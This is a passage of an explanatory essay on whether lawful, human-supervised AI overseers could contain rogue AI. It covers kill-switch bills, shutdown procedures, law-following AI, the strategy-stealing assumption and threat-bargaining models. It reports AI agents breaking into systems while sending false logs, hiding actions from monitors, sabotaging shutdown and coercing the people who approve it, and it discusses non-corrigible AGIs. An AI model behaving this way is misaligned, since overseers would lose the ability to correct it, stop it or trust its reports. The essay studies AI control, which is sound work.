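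|---|---|---|
| Biological | Strongly favours offence | Faster detection, countermeasures made in many places |
| Cyber | Moderately favours offence | Mathematical checking of code, automatic repairs |
| Information, whole population | Unclear, perhaps favours offence | Checking of claims, tools against manipulation |
| Information, individuals | Unclear, depends on context | Personal advisers that detect manipulation |
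| Physical | Depends on context | Better surveillance, faster response, stronger infrastructure |
| Economic niches | Uncertain | Trustworthy AI doing work that a hostile AI could use to gain resources |

There are historical reasons to be more optimistic. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears that the balance between attack and defence will be massively upset to failed predictions that the world would collapse when oil production peaked. Oil prices rose, which gave people reasons to find more oil and use less of it. Similarly, a rise in successful attacks should lead people to spend more on defence. This works only if the early attacks are survivable and leave enough time to adjust.

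Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes, partly because death rates from conflict show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* agrees that this hints at some kind of stability, but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. For example, few people have died from nuclear weapons since 1945, in large part because of deterrence, even though no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. Human attackers also usually want to live in the world after they win, and an AI that doesn't need food or breathable air may not have that reason for restraint.

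In computer security, the incidents of July 2026 suggest that speed is the defenders' main problem. OpenAI's agents took full control of a machine hours before responders began removing their access. Defenders also have advantages, because they can inspect their own code, repair it before an attack and disconnect a machine without anyone's help. Barten and Martin expect mathematical checking and automatic repair to help, but are unsure how well the checking will scale and how quickly organisations will adopt the defences.

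Biological defence has a similar difficulty over a much longer period. In 2020, Britain authorised the first fully tested coronavirus vaccine nearly eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That was exceptionally fast by earlier standards, but far too slow for an outbreak that doubles every week. Barten and Martin's list of defences includes monitoring for new pathogens, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and factories in many places that can make vaccines. Earlier detection helps a lot for the same reason as in the pump factory, if health authorities can act on it. Measures that work against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks, are especially useful because people can put them in place before they know what the threat is.

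Barten and Martin suggest protecting power grids, data centres and transport with better monitoring, drone defences and rapid-response teams. They are unsure whether sensors will cover enough ground and whether governments can buy equipment fast enough. A large grid transformer can take more than a year to replace, so even if an overseer detects an attack within a minute, a city may lack reliable power for months unless the operator has a spare.

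## What is a lawful, human-approved overseer not allowed to do?

An overseer that can find and disable a dangerous machine may still have no legal right to interfere with it. The machine may belong to someone else, be in another country or have done nothing illegal so far. Even when the overseer can legally act, the people in charge of it may refuse permission. These limits restrict only the overseer, because an unconstrained AI acts without anyone's permission.

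The overseer's owners are also responsible for what it does. Barten and Martin point out that a defensive AI built to follow its owners' intentions would in effect have to obey the law, because the owners would be liable if it didn't. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* describes a California law that bars a company sued over harm done by its AI from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

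### Why Byrnes expects good AIs to fail

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would in many scenarios fail to stop bad ones. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. His argument has five premises:

1. Attack and defence are not equally easy, so a good AGI can lose to a bad one.
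2. People do not trust good AGIs enough to let them do what defence requires.
3. Good AGIs have limited resources.
4. A complete defence has to stop people from creating bad AGIs in the first place.
5. Better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society probably won't solve these problems.

He concludes that only extreme measures may be enough.

Byrnes gives examples of the imbalance in the first post of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, in a passage that a reader, Max Ra, quotes in a comment. An out-of-control AGI can steal resources, manipulate people with lies, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. It also doesn't have to coordinate many different people. Preventing bad AGIs is also awkward for a lawful overseer because it means intervening in a laboratory that has not yet harmed anyone.

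Refusing to trust a good AI can be reasonable even when the AI is right. Suppose an overseer's owners think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is secretly untrustworthy. One week it asks to break into another company's data centre to prevent a catastrophe, on evidence that no human can follow. A trustworthy overseer would ask only in a real emergency, say in one week out of 1,000. An untrustworthy one might try it in one week out of ten. Once the overseer has asked, the chance that it is untrustworthy is

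(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.50

The request alone has raised the owners' doubt from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, so they would probably refuse. The overseer would do better to offer evidence that people can check themselves, such as the address of a warehouse full of unexplained machines.

Public opinion may make approval even harder. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. People with that fear might want a strong defence, but many would hesitate to put another AI in charge of it.

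Byrnes sees three drastic options. First, people could forcibly prevent the creation of any AGI. Good AGIs would then not be needed to fight bad ones, but someone would have to monitor every laboratory able to build an AGI. Second, people could rely on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning that they do not accept correction or shutdown from humans. These AGIs could act without approval, but nobody could stop them if they were wrong. Third, people could build a massive defence system against all AGIs after one had caused a catastrophe, if enough people survived to build it. The public might then accept measures it would refuse now.

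He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these measures, because AGIs that are both safe and powerful enough are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use AGIs aggressively, and a flawed attempt could be disastrous.

Byrnes is pessimistic partly because of how he expects institutions to behave. Distrust and weak coordination are serious obstacles, but people can change them, unlike the physics of an attack. How much trust and coordination would have to improve depends partly on who runs the overseer.

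### Five legal forms

Barten and Martin compare defensive AIs to five kinds of human organisation. An overseer could work inside an existing organisation of any of the first four kinds. The fifth, an AI sovereign, would take over the functions of a state or closely advise its chief executive. The table shows when each would have to wait, as inferred from Barten and Martin's descriptions.

| Form | What it may do | Where | When it must wait |
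|---|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend clients' systems against clear attackers | Mainly on the clients' own servers | Until there is a clear attack, for anything beyond general protection |
| Police | Stop lawbreakers, with wider powers than a company | Its own state's territory | Until the AI breaks a law |
| Army | Use force under the law of war | Abroad, and typically not against its own citizens | Until political leaders accept the risk of war |
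| Security service | Carry out secret operations, possibly outside local law | At home or abroad | Until political leaders accept the risk of discovery |
| Sovereign | Anything the state's constitution and laws permit | Mainly its own territory | Until it has legal authority, and perhaps a democratic mandate |

Suppose a transport company owns an AI that runs on servers in the company's home country. The AI has rented computers from forty providers, bought a drone workshop and collected public maps of a neighbouring country's power grid. All of this is legal. An overseer in the neighbouring country correctly concludes that the AI is preparing to attack the grid.

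A security company could strengthen the grid operator's defences and block connections from the rented computers, but breaking into the foreign servers would be a crime in many countries. In the United States, as Common Dreams explains, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access a federal offence punishable by up to twenty years in prison.

The police have no crime to investigate and no authority where the servers are. Many countries punish attempts and conspiracies, so police can sometimes act before the damage is done. But those offences usually depend on what a person intended, and nobody can prosecute software. If the transport company doesn't know about the plan, there may be no criminal to arrest even after the attack begins.

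The army could destroy the servers, but the other country might treat that as an act of war. States also disagree about how early they may strike in self-defence, and an AI that merely owns maps and drones has not attacked anyone. A security service might disable the servers secretly. It is the kind of overseer best suited to acting early, but the hardest for the public to supervise, and the other country could still treat the operation as an act of war if it found out. A sovereign AI could change policy at home, but it would have no more right than any other government to switch off machines abroad.

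Any form of overseer could ask the transport company to turn off its AI. Barten and Martin note that the owner's approval would make stopping the AI lawful. The owner might refuse because it doesn't see a threat, or because it wants its AI to take over. The forty computer providers might be more helpful, since a provider's contract may let it close an account without proof of a crime.

An overseer could also ignore the law. Barten and Martin expect the public backlash to grow with the overseer's power, until even a slight breach of the law might require the overseer to take over the world, which is what its owners built it to prevent.

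### The cost of waiting

Suppose an overseer detects an attack in one minute. A duty officer takes 30 minutes to review the evidence, a lawyer takes two hours and a judge takes six. If the servers are abroad, the other government takes ten more days. The whole process then lasts about ten days and eight and a half hours, and detecting the attack ten times faster would shorten it by 54 seconds.

On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents took full control of a machine within four hours of the security tool's alert. A duty officer with the power to stop everything could have prevented that, but a judge who took six hours to decide would have been too late.

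*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI that had escaped its deployer's control. Officials would first rely on monitoring, then on companies volunteering to disconnect the AI or cancel its credentials. After that, the developer could shut down the model, or the data centre's operator could shut down the building. If these steps failed, the government could try to force network companies to disconnect the AI, and finally try to cut its electricity.

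Each of these responses can fail. A court order can compel an unwilling operator, but it takes time. Blocking the network means reaching many private companies, and one missed connection may be enough for the AI to continue. Cutting grid power may also fail because data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent grid disconnections. Colgan and colleagues say a shutdown is unlikely to succeed if the AI can move to other computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

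In their main example, a firm adapts a licensed model into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented equipment. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent, and the firm, which does, sees nothing wrong.

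The people who approve an overseer's actions can be targets as well as a source of delay. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could persuade, deceive or coerce whoever would otherwise order a shutdown. A corrigible overseer stops when its principals tell it to, so an attacker that fools them can stop the overseer too. An overseer that ignored its principals would keep fighting, but they would be unable to stop it if it made a mistake.

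People can reduce this conflict by treating reversible and irreversible actions differently. A factory overseer might have standing permission to pause a machine or hold a delivery for an hour, but always need two people's approval for demolition. It would still be corrigible, since the owners could restart the machine. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests building in constraints that stop AI agents from taking certain actions without explicit authorisation, and demolition would be a natural candidate.

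OpenAI is moving towards standing permission for its own systems. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." It can grant this permission because it owns the agents and the test environments, but it can't do so for another company's agents. Some pauses are also hard to reverse. For example, restarting a pump factory won't undo the damage caused by stopping it for an hour during a flood.

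### Can governments grant the power in advance?

A legislature can shorten the wait by deciding beforehand who may order a shutdown and on what evidence. US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Straits Times' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers*, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend.

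Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists more specific triggers. The government could act if an AI sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitors or gained unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The government could also act if unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Officials could order a company to reduce the AI's computing power or disable one capability before ordering a full shutdown.

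Several of these triggers require neither a crime nor physical harm, so they would remove much of the difficulty police have with domestic systems. But the bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system whose development would cost over $100 million in computing power. The firm in Colgan and colleagues' example would probably be too small. The company would also carry out the order itself, which works only if it still controls the AI.

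Fixed thresholds can also create a gap, because an AI that knew about the $100 million trigger might aim for $90 million of damage. But a vague trigger would leave officials arguing about whether the emergency had begun.

The proposals have met political resistance. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that on 16 September the US Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 British MPs supported an emergency power to shut down data centres. The government would have to give operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court. The notice protects operators from a mistaken order but could also warn the AI. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September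 that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch.

Governments already have some power over companies that have broken no law. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes a US export-control order that required Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The order shows that a government can stop a major AI service without a new law. But in this case the company cooperated, the systems did not resist, and the shutdown cut off many people who posed no danger.

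Broad emergency powers also carry risks. Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* notes that many US states let governors suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property during a disaster, including a man-made one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan's supreme court struck down a law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Cato wants objective, verifiable findings before a governor can use such powers against AI, and would not accept a laboratory's internal warning without independent scrutiny. The same rule would presumably exclude a warning from an AI overseer alone.

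### Making other AIs follow the law

Another way to reduce the handicap is to put legal limits on the overseen systems too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers build AI agents to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal methods to carry out legal ones. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their owners loyally and break the law whenever that seems worth the risk.

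O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to treat agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. An agent could then violate a duty itself, which would help in the case where the police can find no human criminal. They are most confident in the proposal for high-stakes work such as government, where a person might have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it. They also suggest technical measures to keep AI henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure.

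A law-following version of the transport company's AI could still rent computers and collect maps, since those acts are legal, but it would refuse to launch the attack. The neighbouring country would be safer without sending anyone across the border, but only if the AI recognised the attack as illegal and its training had actually given it a motive to obey the law.

The overseer would also need to follow the law, but this need not slow it down much. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI systems to give each other good legal advice at machine speed, with human lawyers consulted only in some cases. They would also let a law-following AI take some legal risks, so an overseer might pause a machine when it was fairly sure, though not certain, that the law allowed this.

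Limits set in advance may matter most for overseers that work for a state. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) explains that lawsuits and prosecutions are a weak check on governments, partly because officials have legal immunity and taxpayers pay the damages. Fear of prison or disgrace may still restrain a human officer, but an AI that only does what its superiors intend has no such fear by default. An AI police force or army that refused illegal orders would be easier to trust with emergency powers.

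The proposal is weakest against the systems that most need an overseer. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a healthy demand for henchmen if the law does nothing to discourage them, because each legal constraint is "a tax on the principal's goals". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) warns that an agent might obey only while it thinks someone is watching. Even sincere obedience may not be enough for very capable systems. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that laws written by and for humans may not suit superhuman agents, which might also help make and enforce the laws that govern them.

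### How much of the handicap could people remove?

Most of the delay in the approval example comes from policy. A law could let the duty officer order a temporary shutdown at once and have the lawyer and the judge review it afterwards. That would cut the domestic process from eight and a half hours to 31 minutes. A treaty with the other country could cut the ten days to a few hours, or to minutes if both governments agreed on a trigger beforehand.

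Removing the last 30 minutes is harder to justify because it means letting the overseer act alone. The owners would have to trust its judgement without checking the evidence. A new law cannot create that trust, but better testing and a long record of correct decisions might, at least for actions that people can reverse. Barten and Martin also warn that looser rules for defensive AI could be dangerous in themselves or make citizens' lives worse. The overseer would still need some restraint under any law, because people could not live with one that poisoned a valley to stop a factory.

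A lawful overseer also has advantages that partly make up for the delay. Barten and Martin mention money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and cooperation with the authorities. An overseer with government support can ask a bank to freeze an account, a power company to disconnect a building and the public to report strange machines. A fugitive AI has to steal resources or buy them through people who may turn it in, and it risks discovery each time.

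These advantages are greatest once everyone knows that the AI has broken the law. While the transport company's AI prepares its attack, its owner still has a bank account, contracts and lawyers, and could sue anyone who interfered with the AI's servers. Until the AI breaks the law, the overseer's best chance of stopping it is to persuade the owner, the forty providers or the other government. That government may well refuse if it earns taxes from the company or thinks the overseer is a cover for spying.

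## Can safe AIs that hold most resources contain a few unconstrained ones?

Slow approvals and legal limits matter less to an overseer if it and its allies control nearly all the world's money, machines and computing power. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano imagined that humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what people want, controls the other 1 per cent. He argued that at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources might then end up serving purposes that humans like.

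### Ninety-nine groups

In this argument, the humans and their AIs form 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI. Each group follows a plan as good as the AI's. If the AI makes money by building solar farms, the groups build solar farms too, and their profits go to people. The unaligned AI and the 99 groups are all equally strong, so each can expect 1% of the influence over the future, and the groups together can expect 99%.

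The answer depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever an unaligned AI can do to shape the distant future, a human group of about the same size can do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, as they can with money. Christiano requires the influence to be flexible because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

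The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* (2017). In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed total of 1 between them. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions also swaps their shares, so that nobody has a built-in advantage. Taylor showed that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total, for any whole number k above 1. With k = 100, the proof goes as follows:

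1. The minority has one player in 100 and chooses its actions by some rule, which may involve chance.
2. The majority splits into 99 groups of the minority's size, and each group independently chooses its actions by the same rule.
3. Because the game is symmetric, all 100 groups can expect the same share.
4. The shares add up to 1, so each group can expect 1/100 and the majority can expect 99/100.

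The majority has to know the minority's rule to carry out the second step, but Taylor notes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. She also sees a major problem with applying the theorem to the real world, because the best action depends on where a player is. If an AI buys the mine next door, for example, a group with no mine next door can't do the same. The groups would have to copy how the AI turns its circumstances into a plan, and she leaves open how they could do that.

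Christiano's version also depends on people having solved alignment, and he thinks failing to solve it is the most important way the assumption could fail. If every very intelligent AI turned out to want paperclips, building one would be a terrible plan for everyone except people who wanted paperclips. One reader of his essay agreed that united humans with aligned AI and 99 per cent of resources would probably keep their share, but was unsure how the world would get there. This reader usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment, deploy unaligned AIs anyway and lose most of the world's resources to them. A world where humans and aligned AI hold 99 per cent of resources seems more likely if alignment mostly works and the exceptions come from accidents or malicious builders.

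### Moves the majority cannot copy

Christiano admits he has no clean argument for the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail, several of which apply directly to an overseer.

Suppose a country has 100 equal pump factories, each beside its own town. Safe AIs run 99 of them for the townspeople. An unconstrained AI runs the last one, beside a town where nobody lives any more.

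The unconstrained AI can threaten to poison the rivers, but the safe AIs gain nothing by making the same threat because the AI and its machines don't need drinking water. Christiano calls this problem human fragility and gives the examples of an engineered plague and the destruction of ecosystems that people rely on. He adds that the safe AIs could instead have the advantage, since an AI depends on complicated infrastructure that may be easier to break than an ecosystem. But people currently depend on much of the same infrastructure, so the safe AIs could not cut power to the whole country without hurting their own side.

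As a last resort, people could go into cold storage until the danger had passed. Christiano thinks this could work, but that most people would be very unhappy about it and it almost certainly won't be necessary. An overseer that relied on it would have failed to keep to human-compatible options, since few people would accept being frozen.

An attacker can also use persuasion. If a safe AI does whatever its owner wants, the attacker can change what the owner wants instead of killing the owner. People could defend themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings. Christiano thinks they may refuse, because losing contact with other people would be much worse for them than being physically isolated from dangerous things.

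Some values may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano imagines that a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might attract people more easily than a subtler set of values. Those who hold the subtler values cannot copy the other side's campaign, because their message is harder to spread. He considers this problem more important than fragility, partly because it could matter before anyone has powerful AI.

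A threat can also work in bargaining when only one side is willing to make it. In Christiano's example, 99 per cent of agents hold value X and 1 per cent hold value Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The X-agents can't make the same threat, since they would lose nearly everything they already have. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this is, but says he could imagine it being "a big deal".

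Recklessness is different because the agent takes a risk without meaning to destroy anything. Suppose a new industrial process raises output by 10 per cent but has a 1 per cent chance each year of making the country uninhabitable. The unconstrained AI would use the process if its machines could survive the result, and the safe AIs would not. Christiano doesn't think recklessness is a big problem, because causing extinction deliberately is much easier than causing it by accident. He expects this to matter more than the fact that few people are trying to cause extinction, but says he could easily be wrong. Even if he is right, an overseer still has to prevent deliberate attacks, which his argument treats as the easier route to extinction.

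### Unity and spending

The 99 groups might also be less efficient than their opponent. AIs may have goals that are easy to state exactly, so several of them could agree on a compromise and pursue it as one. Humans would have to agree on who controls what they produce together. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined one attack within days, which suggests that AIs can cooperate quickly when they share a goal.

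Christiano doesn't expect this to be a big problem, because people already have reasonable ways to share power. They can fairly divide what they produce, vote on how to use it, or hold a lottery that gives one group control. His answer works best for groups that trust each other or want similar things. It is less reassuring for rival governments, which might disagree about the threat until the unconstrained AI had grown.

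Humans also want things now, such as food, holidays and clean rivers. If the AI spends everything on gaining future influence and humans spend only a tenth of their resources on it, the AI spends 1 unit against their 9.9 and could end up with about 9 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. Some people would also refuse to gain resources by cruel methods that the AI is willing to use. Christiano thinks these preferences will mostly be compatible with defence and growth, though he isn't confident. He regards the spending difference as a one-time advantage for the AI, and suggests that the majority could recover some of it by taxing those who save.

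### How good an approximation is it?

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were. In a poll of readers, 18 of the 23 who gave a probability that the approximation is good enough put it below 50 per cent, and the median was 28 per cent. Byrnes, who expects good AIs to fail in many scenarios, put it at 20 per cent. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, so the poll gives little evidence about whether the assumption is true, but it does show that people can read the same list of failures and disagree widely about how much they matter.

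Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with emphasising two of the failures on the list, raised further objections in the comments on the essay. He thought the word "assumption" was misleading because Christiano was proposing a goal, to make the world one where humans can match an AI's strategies. He thought this goal was worth pursuing only if people could achieve it fairly easily and flexible influence would then get them most of what they want. Otherwise, he thought it would make more sense to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, through a dominant project or an agreement between governments.

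His main objection was that corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept human correction, conflicts with competing successfully over the long term. Suppose the unconstrained factory AI buys a disused harbour for a reason no human understands. A safe AI sees that its town should buy one too, but the townspeople think it is a waste of money and refuse. The safe AI can respect their decision and fall behind, or it can buy a harbour anyway, in which case they have lost some control over the AI.

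Christiano replied that the townspeople want their AI to gain useful resources and leave them in control of those resources, which is a broader wish than any opinion about harbours. An AI that understood this could buy the harbour for them. Wei Dai answered that Christiano had earlier described corrigible AIs as following much narrower wishes, such as fixing a particular bug without causing new ones. He suspected that Christiano was using the narrow meaning to argue that the AI is safe and the broad one to argue that it is competitive. Christiano said the narrow descriptions were for systems used as a step in training, whereas the AI people finally use would learn from a still more capable one.

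Christiano explains in his reply how a safe AI could keep up, but the townspeople would have to trust it with plans they cannot check. Gaining that trust is already difficult for an overseer seeking permission to act in an emergency, and this AI would need it for ordinary business decisions, possibly for decades.

A surprise attack may be the hardest case for the assumption. An AI that could kill everyone in one strike would not need to outgrow anyone, and the 99 groups would have no reason to strike first at an enemy they had not noticed. The humans might in theory have an equally good strategy, but they would not know when to use it.

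### What good values cost

Even if people could align AIs perfectly, good values might still be a competitive disadvantage. Carlsmith examined this problem in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He expects AI to eventually outperform humans at almost all kinds of work, but says this need not make human values uncompetitive. A parent who is bad at fighting can still protect a child by hiring a guard, and AIs could similarly work for human purposes.

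Carlsmith then separates two costs. One is the alignment tax, the extra cost of making an AI pursue the goal its owner chose. The other comes from the goal itself. Suppose two factory AIs both do exactly what their owners want. One owner wants pumps, and the other wants pumps made without lying to customers or polluting the river. The second owner's AI will probably have higher costs, and research that eliminated the alignment tax would not change this difference.

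Good values can put agents at a disadvantage in other ways too. Carlsmith mentions that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, that good agents might have frail humans to protect, and that agents who stop to reflect might lose to those who don't. But bad agents can also have inconvenient rules and vulnerable dependants, so good values won't always be a disadvantage.

He also distinguishes this problem from contests that leave everyone worse off, such as arms races. Both sides in an arms race may prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things, and they can agree to disarm partially if each can trust the other to keep the agreement. An AI that wants paperclips could join such an agreement, because it would rather turn its resources into paperclips than weapons.

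The hardest opponents in the talk are AIs with "locust-like" values, a label Carlsmith came to regret because it makes them sound like pests. These AIs want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, for no further purpose. A locust-like AI that reached a new galaxy might use up nearly all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would copy that strategy. An agreement to stop the waste wouldn't help either, because it would offer the AI less of the only thing it wants. For the same reason, an agreement to end an arms race wouldn't help against an AI that values weapons for their own sake.

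It is unclear how likely such an opponent is. Carlsmith concedes that he picks the most troublesome of all possible values, and that real competitors may never hold them. However, locust-like AIs could arise without anyone deliberately designing them. If AIs that come to value growth for its own sake grow faster than the rest, competition could gradually favour them. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require people to limit this kind of competition, although he is frightened by the central control this might take.

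### Would defence win in space?

A reader of Carlsmith's talk on LessWrong thought he was too worried. The reader put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and estimated that ignoring locust-like AIs would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. The second figure follows from the first if such AIs ruin everything where attack has the advantage and almost nothing where defence does.

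The reasoning is that places in space are far apart, and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources. Whoever arrives first can use a small part of the local resources for defences, and an attacker would have to send far more to overcome them. The reader also gave some reasons for doubt. The most efficient large structures might be too slow to dodge an attack, so defenders would have to use less efficient ones. An attacker might also be able to start destructive chain reactions, such as making stars explode.

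The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. The reader estimated a chance of around 40 per cent that some agent could cause it, based on what well-informed people had said. If so, an agent with very few resources could destroy everything, and the majority would need to police every place where someone might try. The reader didn't count vacuum decay as an exception to the claim that defence has the advantage, because the attacker gains no resources from it, but the majority would still be destroyed.

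Another commenter observed that strong defences also protect wrongdoers. If a distant colony began to torture its inhabitants, nobody could invade to stop it. Strong defences would therefore help an overseer protect its own territory but make it harder to enforce limits in anyone else's.

These are rough personal estimates about a very distant future, and they don't carry over easily to Earth, where the 99 safe factories are only a few hours' drive from the unconstrained one and share its air and rivers. If people lose on Earth, they may never find out whether defence wins in space.

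### How long could a majority last?

Christiano and Carlsmith describe handicaps without saying how quickly they would matter. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose both sides grow exponentially, nobody attacks anybody, and the majority's growth rate is lower by d per year. After t years, the ratio of the majority's resources to the minority's is

R(t) = 99 × e<sup>−dt</sup>

The two sides are equal when R is 1, which happens after ln(99)/d years, or about 4.6/d.

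| Growth handicap per year (d) | Years until the minority holds 10% | Years until the two sides are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 240 | 460 |
| 0.05 | 48 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

The handicap might come from spending on people. Suppose each side's resources would grow at a rate of 0.5 a year, doubling about every 17 months, if it reinvested everything. If the majority spends a tenth of its gains on food, housing and leisure, it grows at 0.45, so d is 0.05 and its lead lasts about 92 years.

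Now suppose machines can build more machines so quickly that the rate is 5 a year, a doubling about every seven weeks. If the majority spends the same tenth, d is 0.5 and its lead lasts only about nine years. Spending on comforts that a majority could sustain in a slow economy might therefore end its lead quickly in a fast one.

The model may overstate the handicap from this kind of spending. People need only so much food and housing, so these costs would become a smaller share of a growing economy and the handicap would shrink. But a rule that delayed every new factory by a month would keep slowing growth however rich the majority became. The model may also understate the danger, because an AI could become dangerous long before it held half of all resources.

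### Taxing the minority or shutting it down

Christiano points out that a large coalition of humans can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it. In some games, a majority can also get more than its proportional share. In Taylor's example, each player picks a number, and those who picked the most popular one share the prize. If there are enough numbers to choose from, a majority that secretly agrees on a random one can take almost everything.

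A tax that slows the minority's growth by d cancels its advantage. The majority has to take about 5 per cent of the minority's resources each year if d is 0.05, and about 39 per cent if d is 0.5. The minority would have far more reason to resist the higher tax.

The majority also has to find the resources it wants to tax. Suppose the minority hides a tenth of its resources, and the tax exactly cancels the growth advantage of the other nine-tenths. The hidden part starts at 0.1 per cent of the world's resources but still grows faster than the majority's. With d at 0.05, the minority catches up after about 138 years instead of 92. With d at 0.5, it takes about 14 years instead of nine. Finding 90 per cent of the minority's resources therefore gives the majority only about 50 per cent more time.

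Shutting the minority down is better if the majority can do it. Suppose the overseer has a 5 per cent chance each year of finding the unconstrained AI and stopping it for good. If d is 0.05, the AI has about a 1 per cent chance of surviving until the two sides have equal resources. If d is 0.5, it has a 62 per cent chance, because it needs to survive for only nine years. Slower growth by the unconstrained AI gives even a mediocre overseer many more chances to stop it.

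### Threats need no growth

None of these times apply if the unconstrained AI can credibly threaten to destroy what the majority has. Suppose the majority holds 99 of 100 units, the AI demands an even split, and p is the chance that the AI carries out its threat if the majority refuses. The majority keeps 99 × (1 − p) units on average if it refuses and 50 if it accepts, so accepting is better once p is above about 49.5 per cent.

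A smaller demand can succeed with a much less credible threat. If the AI asks for only 10 units in total, the majority keeps 90 by accepting, so it does better to accept once p is above about 9 per cent. People would probably give in at even lower odds, because most would consider their own deaths worse than losing 99 units of resources.

This calculation leaves out the possibility that the AI will make another demand once the majority gives in. The majority may do better with a firm policy of never giving in, provided the AI believes the majority will stick to it. That policy is less likely to deter an AI that expects people to shut it down anyway, since it has little to lose by carrying out its threat.

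The AI's share of the world's resources enters the calculation only as the amount it already has. With 1 per cent, or even 0.01 per cent, it could make its demand as soon as it had a weapon the majority couldn't stop. Trying to tax it or shut it down might then provoke the attack. The majority would first have to find and disable the weapon, or make sure that people could survive its use. For the 99 factory towns, survival could mean having drinking water that doesn't come from the rivers.

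## Would a single dominant overseer solve the problem?

If people can't disarm an AI that already has a devastating weapon, they might try to stop anyone from building the AI or the weapon. One proposal is to give this job to an overseer far stronger than everything it polices. An overseer 800 Elo points ahead of its opponent would win about 99 per cent of the time, according to the formula that Engels and colleagues used.

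The overseer also has to stay ahead, so it can't let anyone build an equal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could be an AI, a world government or one dominant country. It might leave most decisions to others, as long as nobody could overrule or remove it.

### The AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), outlines such an overseer, the "AI Nanny". Goertzel thought that technology would let small groups do more damage with less money and skill, that nobody could halt its progress, and that people would become less able to monitor it. He also thought nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably stay friendly. The Nanny would delay the Singularity, a period of explosive change driven by such AIs, until people had worked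 out how to get through it safely, and would then give up its role.

| Component of the Nanny | Its part in enforcement |
|---|---|
| Intelligence about as far above people as people are above apes | Recognising dangerous projects |
| Links to worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world | Observing |
| Control of a huge number of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and automated buildings | Intervening |
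| A duty to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to do its job | Staying dominant |
| Strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its intelligence | Staying predictable |
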